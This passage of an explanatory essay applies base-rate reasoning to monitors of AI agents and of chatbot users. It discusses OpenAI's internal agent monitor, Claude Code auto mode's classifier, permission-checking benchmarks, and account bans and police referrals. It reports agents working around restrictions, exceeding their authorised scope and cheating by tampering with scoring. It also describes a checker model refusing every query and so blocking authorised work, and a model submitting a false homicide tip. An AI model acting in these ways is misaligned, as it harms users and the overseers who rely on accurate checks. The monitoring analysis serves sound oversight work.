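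Suppose a detector catches all 20 but also flags one harmless event in 1,000. The 20 true flags then arrive among about 1,000 false ones, so precision is 2 percent. Cutting the false-positive rate to one in 100,000 raises precision only to about 67 percent. Axelsson concluded that intrusion detectors are limited far more by their ability to suppress false alarms than by their ability to recognise attacks.

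His example also shows why the unit of counting matters. If an attack touches ten events, one correct flag is enough to discover it, so a detector that misses half the events could still find nearly every such attack, provided its misses are independent. The operator of an agent monitor can likewise count actions, sessions or whole incidents. The miss rate per action may be much higher or lower than the miss rate per incident, so a reported miss rate is of little use unless the report names the unit.

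*Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) examines why few organisations relied on anomaly-based detectors, which learn what normal network traffic looks like, even though researchers had published many of them. It suggests that one reason was the harm errors cause. Recommending the wrong book does a shop almost no harm, but a false alarm on a network takes up an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion can be ruinous. Normal traffic also varies so much that harmless oddities turn up constantly.

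Their most useful point for agents is what they called the semantic gap. An anomaly detector shows that activity is unusual, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack. The answer may depend on the organisation's own rules, which are often vague. Treating unusual activity as an attack is the same mistake as reading a Crosscheck match as proof of fraud. A Social Security number could at least settle whether two voter records belonged to one person, but there is no equivalent number to settle whether an agent's unusual shortcut was acceptable.

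Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to pick a narrow target and to understand what their detectors were responding to. An engineer who monitors agents could apply this by replacing "flag unusual behaviour" with, for example, "flag any attempt to use a credential that the user did not supply". Someone can check afterwards whether a flag from the narrower rule was right.

### OpenAI's monitor and the problem of unseen misses

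In *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (March 2026), OpenAI described a monitor that covers 99.9 percent of the coding work agents do inside the company. The monitor uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking to read everything the agent saw and did, including its commands and written reasoning. It sends more severe cases to a person within 30 minutes. Because the monitor usually reads a session after the damage would have happened, its flags lead to an investigation rather than a block.

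The monitor had processed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 led to moderate-severity alerts, and none led to an alert at the highest level. OpenAI found agents that worked around restrictions to finish a task, but no evidence that they had motives beyond the task, such as preserving themselves.

These counts give an upper bound on the monitor's false alarm rate. If the total was 20 million sessions, for instance, at most about one innocent session in 20,000 received a moderate alert. The counts don't show how many sessions the monitor missed, and OpenAI acknowledged that it lacks a good measure of this. The 1,000 alerts could represent half of all the sessions that deserved one, or only a twentieth.

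The absence of top-level alerts has the same weakness. By the 3/*n* rule, finding none in 20 million sessions rules out rates above about one in seven million, but only for misconduct that the monitor would detect. An agent that evaded detection every time would also trigger no alerts.

OpenAI also reported that the monitor caught every case that employees raised on their own. That is reassuring, but employees and a monitor are both likely to notice the most obvious cases, much as two databases in Texas could be out of date for the same reason. The monitor may also share blind spots with the agents, because OpenAI built both.

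An election office can look for misses by randomly checking unflagged cases, but this is very slow when the problem is this rare. If the monitor misses serious misconduct in one session in 100,000, staff would have to read 100,000 sessions, on average, to find one case. Staff can find misses more quickly by running the monitor on cases whose answers are already known.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with a monitor for cheating in its tests of AI models. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then estimated its miss rate on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. AISI still calls its results lower bounds. A monitor that does well on these examples may still miss kinds of cheating that people didn't spot.

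Another option is to pay outsiders to look for weaknesses. An employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, and an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

### How auto mode decides what to block

Claude Code's auto mode, which replaced most of the permission requests that testers readily approved, checks commands before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains its design. Fixed rules let routine actions through, and a classifier checks the rest in two stages. The first stage quickly decides whether to allow or block an action, and leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, the second stage reasons step by step before deciding.

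The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that an agent couldn't persuade the classifier to allow an action, and left out the output because it might contain hostile instructions. Anthropic accepts that its classifier will sometimes lack a relevant fact, such as whether the agent looked up a job's identifier or made it up. OpenAI's monitor reads the explanations and output too.

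Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. The last column of this table also depends on the assumption that one action in 10,000 is dangerous.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed | Precision if 1 in 10,000 is dangerous |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
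| Quick first stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 0.1% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 2% |

The second stage removes about 95 percent of the false flags, but also about a ninth of the true ones. It does this without new evidence, whereas reviewers in election offices caught errors by checking information the software had not used. Ruth's clerk had nothing to gain from thinking harder about two records that agreed. A slower review of the same evidence helps here because the first-stage classifier is designed to answer quickly, in one word, and leaves many errors to correct.

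With only 52 dangerous actions in the sample, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. The sample also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so it leaves out any dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. As with Crosscheck, there was good evidence for one claim, that the command was destructive, but poor evidence for the claim that mattered, that the user had not authorised it.

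Later figures are better, though they come from different tests. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protected, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught.

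Adding evidence improved detection, much as adding Social Security digits to names and birth dates improved voter-roll matching. Anthropic's August article gives no new false-positive rate, so it is unclear whether the monitor also blocked more harmless actions.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. This is only modest evidence in favour of auto mode, because users chose their own mode, perhaps using manual approval for riskier work, and a model graded the harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs across all sessions.

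### When 2 percent precision is good enough

If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a million actions include 100 dangerous ones. At its published rates, auto mode would block 83 of them, along with about 4,000 harmless actions. That is 48 false blocks for each correct one, or a precision of about 2 percent.

The base rate here is a guess, and precision is almost proportional to it. Precision would be about 17 percent if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, and about 0.2 percent if one in 100,000 were.

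Two percent precision is tolerable for auto mode because a false block usually leads to just one retry, but an election office that cancelled registrations with that precision would deserve to lose in court. When the classifier blocks an action, it returns its reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. If a retry takes a minute, auto mode wastes about 48 minutes for each dangerous action it stops. Deleting a colleague's work or leaking a password can easily do more harm than that, so the block passes the threshold rule.

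Suppose instead that a flag ended the session. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, describes an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. If each false flag destroyed half a night's work, or three and a half hours, operators would lose almost 170 hours of work for each dangerous action they stopped. Saving the agent's progress would reduce the loss, but operators would still have to notice the interruption and restart the agent.

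False flags also accumulate over a session. An agent that takes 200 harmless actions, each with a 0.4 percent chance of a false flag, has about a 55 percent chance of at least one. A monitor that shut down agents on the first flag would therefore end more than half of these harmless sessions, and users would soon turn the monitor off.

An accusation needs much stronger evidence than a block does. If the operator recorded every block as misconduct by the agent or the user who assigned the task, about 98 percent of the entries would be false. A researcher who used that log to decide which model was untrustworthy would mostly be measuring how often each one triggered false alarms.

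The same arithmetic makes counts of blocks hard to interpret. Vorwerck reports that about 10 percent of sessions at Gusto, a business software company, included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may be, but a session with 26 harmless actions would also have a 10 percent chance of a block at the published false-positive rate. Gusto would have to investigate a sample of the blocks to know whether they were useful.

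Auto mode takes a stronger step only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. It then hands control back to the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

Three blocks in a row would be very strong evidence of danger if the errors were independent. A flag from auto mode has a likelihood ratio of about 83/0.4, or 208. Starting from odds of 1 to 9,999, one flag raises the probability of danger to 2 percent, two would raise it to about 81 percent, and three to 99.9 percent. In practice, the agent is often retrying the same task, and the classifier may be missing the same fact each time. Running SAVE twice on a naturalised citizen has the same problem. Asking the user is sensible because the user knows what they wanted.

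The limit of 20 blocks is easier to reach by accident. At the published rate, an agent would collect 20 false blocks in about 5,000 harmless actions, so the operator of a very long session should expect to hit the limit eventually. A limit on blocks per 100 actions would apply more evenly to long and short sessions.

### Some actions are too dangerous to leave to a monitor

The worse a missed danger is compared with a needless block, the lower the threshold for blocking should be. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, an action that the classifier has cleared still has about a 1 in 59,000 chance of being dangerous. So if a missed danger is more than about 59,000 times as bad as a needless block, the operator should block every action, flagged or not, and the monitor is no longer useful.

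Operators apply this reasoning to particular kinds of action. Engineers at Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands outright. Auto mode's classifier should likewise never approve sending code or secrets outside the organisation, even if the user asks. An agent that never needs to delete a production database shouldn't have permission to do it, and then nobody has to estimate how often a monitor would catch the attempt.

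When work is risky but necessary, a person can take over. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each step by hand when an agent works on live systems. He in effect applies the threshold rule, telling Vorwerck that he weighs the time saved against what the agent could get wrong and "how catastrophic that would be".

### When the request leaves out the rules

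Auto mode did much worse on ambiguous requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on AmPermBench, a set of 128 tasks they built around routine computer maintenance, such as cancelling jobs or cleaning up old files. Each request makes the user's aim clear but leaves open how far the agent may go.

The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81 percent of those that went beyond the permitted scope, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Fixed rules allowed more than a third of the actions without sending them to the classifier. Among the 160 actions it evaluated, the classifier missed 70.3 percent of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the authorised ones.

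The last two figures mean that the classifier blocked 29.7 percent of unauthorised actions and 31.9 percent of authorised ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.93. A block on these tasks was therefore no evidence that the agent had exceeded its authority. On Anthropic's own samples, the ratio was about 208.

Ji and colleagues say that their results don't contradict Anthropic's, because the workloads are so different. They are right, and the difference makes published error rates harder to use. A rate measured on one company's daily work may be badly wrong for another whose employees write vaguer requests, so an operator has to measure the rate on its own traffic.

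*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) explains much of the gap. It compares Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, which all use a model to check the agent's actions, on the same 128 tasks. The three checkers missed 54 to 93 percent of the unauthorised actions and blocked 10 to 37 percent of the authorised ones. None blocked unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

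The researchers then looked at why the benchmark classed 143 actions as unauthorised. Of these, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, for example, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files from a certain range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the user hadn't specified whose files to delete.

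A careful colleague might have guessed the rule, or asked. But the label "unauthorised" came from the answer key, and the same deletion could be correct under a different key. Sommer and Paxson worried about this lack of ground truth. Before counting these as monitor errors, an operator has to decide whether the user, the agent or the monitor should have supplied the rule.

To find out how much the missing rules mattered, Yang and colleagues added to each request a sentence stating its limits, then ran the checkers on the same actions.

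| Checker | Unauthorised actions missed: original request | Unauthorised actions missed: limits stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | Authorised actions blocked: limits stated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which rarely happens when an operator only moves a threshold. With the limits stated, a block had a likelihood ratio between 20 and 50, depending on the product, so it was real evidence again.

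The samples were small, and the checkers were inconsistent. Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 unauthorised actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. A single test of such a monitor can therefore be far off, even on identical cases. The sentences also came from the answer key, so they left nothing out. Real users would write less complete sentences, and nobody has tested how much those would improve the results.

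Replacing the checker with a stronger model did much less. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more unauthorised actions. Claude Code seemed to improve, from 10 misses in 24 to one, but the new model had refused to answer every time the second stage consulted it, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134, a failure that the miss rate alone would not have shown.

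Giving the checker more information about the files and jobs involved didn't help overall either, unless it was also given the rules. The fact that a file belongs to someone else is useful only if the checker also has the rule that puts such files off limits. In a separate comparison of ten model settings, stating the rules cut the average miss rate from 58 to 9 percent, and adding the output of earlier commands then cut it to 2 percent.

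Stating the limits also changed what the agents did. When Yang and colleagues reran the 128 tasks on all three products with the limits stated, none of the 384 runs included an unauthorised action. With the original requests, 13 of Claude Code's runs, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's had ended with unauthorised changes.

The operator of an AI agent can lower the base rate of misconduct directly, for example by writing clearer instructions, whereas an election office can't reduce the number of people who move. Lowering the base rate is often the easiest improvement available, but it also makes the monitor's remaining flags less precise, because there is less real misconduct to find.

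### A better-behaved agent makes flags less reliable

The base rate also depends on which model the agent runs on. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, publishes how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the system that scores them or crossing a boundary they should respect. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the average share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios as 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The same average was 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

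Suppose that, for every model, a monitor catches 83 percent of the runs with cheating and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. The table uses these invented error rates.

| Model | Runs with cheating | True flags per 1,000 runs | False flags per 1,000 runs | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 7 | 50 | 12% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 34 | 48 | 42% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 66 | 46 | 59% |
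| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 422 | 25 | 95% |

If a company switched from Grok 4.7 to GPT-6.2 Astra without changing its monitor, the precision of the monitor's flags would fall from 95 to 12 percent because the new model cheats far less often. Reviewers would have 57 flags to check per 1,000 runs instead of 447. The company should keep the new model and stop treating a single flag as near-proof that a run was dishonest.

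The raw share of flagged runs would also mislead the company. The monitor would flag 5.6 percent of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, seven times the real cheating rate, and 44.7 percent of Grok 4.7's, which is below the real rate. False positives inflate the share when cheating is rare, and missed cases lower it when cheating is common. A developer who compares two models by counting flags would therefore understate the difference in how often they cheat.

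Gray Swan's rates come from test scenarios, so an operator can't use them to predict how often an agent will cheat in its own work. They are also imprecise. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Over that range, the imaginary monitor's precision would vary from about 17 to 58 percent.

Other tests give different rates. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, each model cheated in between 7.8 and 14.1 percent of its 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. In those tests, a model has to find a hidden piece of text within set limits, which may lead to more cheating than an ordinary office task would. An operator is better off using published rates for a rough range and then sampling its own sessions.

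The monitor's error rates probably won't stay fixed either. A more capable agent may break rules in ways that are harder to recognise, and a monitor tuned on one model's behaviour may misclassify another's. A measured detection rate can also become inaccurate if newer agents write down less of the reasoning that the monitor relied on. Operators should repeat the test with known cases whenever they change the agent's model, just as an election office should recheck its matching rule when it changes a data source.

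### Matching the action to the alert

A voter's suspension should lapse automatically unless someone confirms the flag, but an agent has no similar right to its access. If a flag suggests severe damage is under way, the operator can cut the agent off immediately, even if the flag is probably false, and keep it off until a person reviews the flag. The people who depend on the agent lose time while they wait, so the operator needs enough reviewers to check flags quickly.

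In less urgent cases, the operator should start with the mildest step that would prevent the harm, as an election office should. The table is for an operator that has measured its monitor on its own work and has already removed any permissions the agent doesn't need.

| What the operator has | What it may do now | What it needs before going further |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual behaviour that breaks no stated rule | Log it and include it in the sample for review | A specific rule that the agent broke |
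| One classifier flag | Block that action, give the reason and let the agent try another way | More flags, or evidence the classifier did not use |
| Repeated flags in one session | Pause the agent, save its work and ask the user | Permission records or system logs that support the flags |
| A flag that independent records support | End the session, withdraw the agent's access and search other sessions for the same behaviour | A person's account of what happened and what the user had authorised |
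| A completed investigation that confirms misconduct | Undo the damage, tell those affected and stop using the model for similar work | Separate evidence about intent before blaming the user |
| A credible flag of severe damage under way | Cut off access immediately and have a person review it within minutes | Confirmation before accusing anyone or making the shutdown permanent |

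## Apply the method to monitors of people who use AI systems

An AI agent that a monitor wrongly blocks can usually try something else, but a person wrongly flagged while using the agent may lose an account with years of work in it or be visited by the police. AI companies also have less to check a flag against than election offices do, because no record shows whether a user's question about guns was research for a novel.

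### From a conversation to a report

Screening usually starts with software that reads conversations. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers that are versions of its Claude models, each of which checks for one kind of policy violation during the conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar mix of classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists. Both companies also compare uploaded images with hashes (digital fingerprints) of known child sexual abuse material.

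Other signals come from the account as a whole. In its EU transparency report for 2024, OpenAI described software that tracks each account's past violations and sends automatic warnings, and said that repeated misuse could get an account terminated. Anthropic also bans accounts created from countries it doesn't serve, according to its *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*.

At OpenAI, trained staff then look at a flagged account, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for closer investigation. If the investigation finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

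Each step depends on a different claim. The classifier's flag means that some text resembles forbidden content, a ban is justified only if the user broke a rule, and a police referral is justified only if the user may soon hurt someone. The first claim can be true when the last is false, just as two records matched by Crosscheck could belong to the same person even though that person had not committed fraud.

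The strength of the evidence also depends on the detection method. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) states that the company sent 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such cases. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matches and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued images. A hash match is strong evidence that a file is a known one. The classifier judges unfamiliar images, so it probably makes more mistakes, and it helps that Anthropic counts the two separately. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives a single total of 126,597 reports for the same period. In 2024, at least, a human moderator checked the images that OpenAI's classifiers flagged before the company reported them.

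### Age prediction

The mildest of the three actions considered here limits what a user can see. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be more careful with information about violence and weapons when a user's recent chats showed warning signs. The company was also working to apply the stricter limits to anyone it predicts is under 18, "even if their chats show no signs of violent intent", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

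Age prediction has a big statistical advantage over a citizenship check, because minors are not rare. Suppose 10 percent of a billion users are under 18, and the software recognises 90 percent of them but classifies 5 percent of adults as minors. It would flag 90 million minors and 45 million adults, so its precision would be about 67 percent. With the same error rates, a check for a trait shared by one person in 10,000 would have a precision of about 0.2 percent.

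If ChatGPT only leaves out some detail about a rifle, most of the 45 million adults will never notice, and the threshold rule supports acting on a fairly weak prediction. The harm is greater if they have to prove their age. OpenAI requires some users to verify their identity or age, which can mean sending in an identity document, and may deactivate the accounts of those who don't. Customers in Italy have 60 days to verify, after which OpenAI disables their accounts until they do.

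An adult whom the software mistakes for a minor can use a check like this to correct the error. But if users lose their accounts for ignoring the check, a mild restriction becomes a harsh one for anyone who has no document, doesn't want to send it to a company or misses the email. Texas made the same mistake with its 30-day limit for flagged voters.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), which describes how the company enforces its rules, gives no error rate for age prediction. Counting corrections would not supply one, because adults may complain about being treated as children, but a 15-year-old who gets the adult version has no reason to complain. OpenAI could run the software on users whose ages it has confirmed and publish how often it mistakes adults for minors and minors for adults, broken down by age group. An 18-year-old is presumably much easier to mistake for a minor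 than a 50-year-old, so an average for all adults would hide most of the problem.

### Account bans

Anthropic publishes its totals every six months. The earlier column comes from the version of the page that Anthropic released in January 2026.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
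| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3% | 11% |
| Share of all bans overturned | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Users appealed about 3.5 percent of bans in both periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. These totals could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, that its reviewers became more willing to admit them, or that one bad rule led to bans for many innocent users.

They also don't establish the overall error rate. If every unappealed ban was correct, about 0.4 percent of the bans in 2026 were wrong. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, Anthropic wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The truth is probably nearer the low end, since someone who runs thousands of fake accounts is unlikely to appeal each ban. But some users may have given up instead of appealing, just as some eligible voters don't answer a county clerk's letter. Some appeals may also have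 been pending when Anthropic counted, since the company warns that its replies are slower than usual.

Anthropic's page gives no false-positive rate, precision or detection rate for bans. The section on accuracy and possible error in OpenAI's EU report for 2024 gives no error rate for terminated accounts. According to the report, people usually review the violations behind a termination, and experts check the reviewers' work. OpenAI also reports that a new moderation model scored 42 percent better on an internal test, but we can infer little about precision from that without the old score.

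OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company's EU data files warnings under "suspension," so adding up the suspensions overstates how many people lost access. Comparing reversal rates between companies can also mislead. The European Commission reports that online platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed to them. Anthropic's rate of 11 percent might mean that its bans are more accurate, but a low rate can also result from reviewers rejecting valid appeals.

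A banned Claude user can log in, fill out an appeal form and, in most cases, download their data. The download makes a wrongful ban less harmful, even if the appeal takes months. OpenAI is looser about notice. It says it "may notify" users of its decision and the reasons for it. Users can appeal by email or through its support page, and OpenAI warns that misusing the complaints process can lead to further action. That warning may be necessary to control spam, but it could also discourage people with honest complaints.

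On 5 June 2026 a fault at OpenAI wrongly suspended some accounts. OpenAI fixed it in under three hours, according to Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026), a copy of the company's status log. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user reports getting a ban email that day and then an automated rejection of their appeal. A support employee suggested appealing again but couldn't promise a date. If the same fault caused this ban, OpenAI's appeals process upheld it after the company had publicly admitted the error.

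In a second forum post, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a cybersecurity recruiter describes pasting candidates' résumés into ChatGPT to screen them for jobs that involve attacking a client's systems to find weaknesses. OpenAI banned the account for "Cyber Abuse" and refused the appeal in what looked like a form letter. This is one user's unverified report, but the mistake it describes is plausible. Such résumés are full of hacking terms, so a classifier could detect those terms correctly and still mistake the recruiter for an attacker. If so, false positives will be concentrated among people who write about dangerous things for a living, such as security researchers, crime novelists and historians of war.

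Outside reviewers often lack the evidence they need to help. The Appeals Centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes between EU users and social media platforms. In the vast majority of its cases about suspended accounts, the platforms could not or would not hand over the content behind the decision. Reviewers without that content have no more evidence to work from than Ruth's clerk did.

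### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shot and killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school. Police found her dead inside the school, apparently by suicide, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI's software had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who decided whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. The company made no referral because it did not see "credible and imminent planning". CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that staff had considered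 alerting the police.

After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its software for spotting returning banned users had missed. The ban hadn't kept her off ChatGPT, and it meant OpenAI could no longer see what she wrote on the account it was worried about.

The monitor worked as intended in June 2025, and the disagreement is about what OpenAI should have done with the flag. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to the German broadcaster DW. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September, The New York Times (2026) reports. The province's attorney general then asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies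 could be held accountable (iNFOnews.ca, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

OpenAI has loosened its referral rules, although their wording has barely changed. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* describes the earlier rule, which let a human reviewer report someone who posed an imminent threat to others. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may not mention the target, means and timing of a planned attack. Some of these changes began months before her letter. She added that if OpenAI discovered the June 2025 account today, the company would refer it. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of its detection thresholds.

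The policy OpenAI published in April 2026 still requires a risk that is "imminent and credible". The same account would now meet that standard, though it didn't in 2025, so users can't tell from the wording what will lead to a police report.

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. It gave no breakdown and, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, no baseline for comparison. We therefore don't know how many flagged accounts its staff examined, how many of the people referred were dangerous or what the police did. The first of OpenAI's planned safety reports is due in early 2027.

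People outside OpenAI heard of this account only because of the attack, so it is not enough to judge the threshold by. Judging it fairly also requires knowing how many of the similar accounts that OpenAI banned in 2025 belonged to people who never hurt anyone. Reporting them all would have been an easy choice if there were five and a very hard one if there were 50,000.

### One in a million

Suppose a company has 1 billion users, and 1,000 of them, or one in a million, are planning violence. Its classifier detects 90 percent of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.01 percent of everyone else. That gives 900 true flags and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 percent of the flags are correct. If the company sent every flag to the police, officers would investigate about 111 innocent people for each person they investigated who was planning violence.

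We can now add two more stages. First, trained reviewers read the whole conversation and the account's history, keeping 80 percent of the true flags and 2 percent of the false ones. Investigators then look for evidence outside the conversation, such as a public threat or a warning from someone who knows the user. Of the remaining flags, they find such evidence for 75 percent of the true ones and 2.5 percent of the false ones.

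| Cases remaining after | Planning violence | Not planning violence | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The classifier | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Reading the whole conversation | 720 | 2,000 | 26% |
| Finding outside evidence | 540 | 50 | 92% |

The last stage multiplies the odds by 30 because it uses new evidence. If the investigators had only reread the same conversation, they would probably have repeated many of the first reader's mistakes, such as taking a thriller plot for a real plan. They might have kept 95 percent of the true cases and 80 percent of the false ones, which would have raised precision only to about 30 percent.

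Each stage also loses some real cases. The classifier missed 100 of the 1,000 planners, and the two later stages dropped another 360. At Tumbler Ridge, the loss happened during human review.

These results depend heavily on the base rate, which nobody knows. If one user in ten million is planning violence, the final group contains 54 planners and 50 innocent people, and precision falls from 92 to 52 percent.

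The example also assumes that the classifier judges each person once. If it wrongly flags 0.01 percent of innocent *conversations*, and the errors are independent, someone who has 500 innocent conversations a year has about a 5 percent chance of at least one false flag. Among a billion such users, the classifier would wrongly flag almost 49 million a year.

### How sure should a company be before it calls the police?

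One argument for a lower threshold is that missing an attack can have terrible consequences. A mistaken police visit is frightening, but most people would accept many of them to prevent a school shooting. The police may also have information the company lacks, such as earlier calls to the same address or a record of gun ownership, so a company that waits for a complete case may be waiting for evidence only the police can find.

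In the example, if the company referred every case that remains after reviewers read the whole conversation, without waiting for outside evidence, it would report 180 more people who are planning violence and 1,950 more who are not. That is about 11 innocent people for each additional planner. This lower threshold is right if failing to report a planner is more than about 11 times as bad as reporting an innocent person.

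Many people would readily accept that trade, but referring a planner does not always prevent an attack. If it does so one time in ten, the company reports about 108 more innocent people for each additional attack prevented. If planners are also ten times rarer than assumed, the figure rises to more than 1,000.

The argument for a higher threshold is the harm that a report can do to those people. If armed officers arrive at the home of someone in a mental health crisis, that person may panic. Someone who was writing fiction, making a dark joke or admitting anger to a machine may have to explain the conversation to the police, family or an employer. The report may stay in police files even after officers have dismissed it.

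Innocent users lose privacy before anyone calls the police. In the example, reviewers read the private conversations of 100,000 innocent people whatever threshold the company uses for referrals. Some users with violent thoughts may then stop talking to a chatbot that might have calmed them down or directed them to help. Those with real plans can move to another service. paNOW's *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy complaint puts focus on messaging and social media firms* (2026) reports that an FBI complaint in October 2026 described extensive online conversations involving the Tumbler Ridge attacker as she planned the shooting, and turned attention to messaging and social media companies. Eby responded that all such companies must be accountable for reporting talk of harm. That would make it harder to escape a monitor by changing services, but it would also multiply the number of innocent people under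 review.

On balance, OpenAI was right to stop expecting users to spell out a target, means and timing, since a real attacker may never type all three. That doesn't justify referring every violent conversation to police. Uncertain cases are better handled with steps between a ban and a police visit. OpenAI already alerts some parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress, and in April it planned to let adults name a trusted contact. Police could also check their own records before visiting anyone, which would supply the independent evidence that the company can't get, although the company can't force them to stop at a records check.

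### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filled out a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website that collects tips about open homicides. It falsely indicated that it might have information about one of the murders. Anthropic had told it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

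The police first heard about the tip on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them (CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026)). They searched the website's records and found that the tip had been marked as spam and never reached investigators. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic listed wrongly submitted forms among several kinds of unintended action and judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

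This case shows how easily an automated report can reach an authority with nobody checking it, although the model was not a monitor reporting a user. No person at Anthropic approved the tip before the model sent it, and the company took almost twelve weeks to warn the recipient. The only check that worked was the spam label at the recipient's end. A more convincing tip that named a real person might not have been labelled spam, and detectives could have spent those weeks investigating that person because of a task the model had made up.

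### Safeguards for each action

If software predicts that a user is a minor, the company should tell the user that it has applied stricter limits and offer at least two ways to prove their age, one of which doesn't require an identity document. If the user doesn't respond, the company should keep the limits in place. It shouldn't close the account, because a guess about someone's age doesn't justify that much harsher action.

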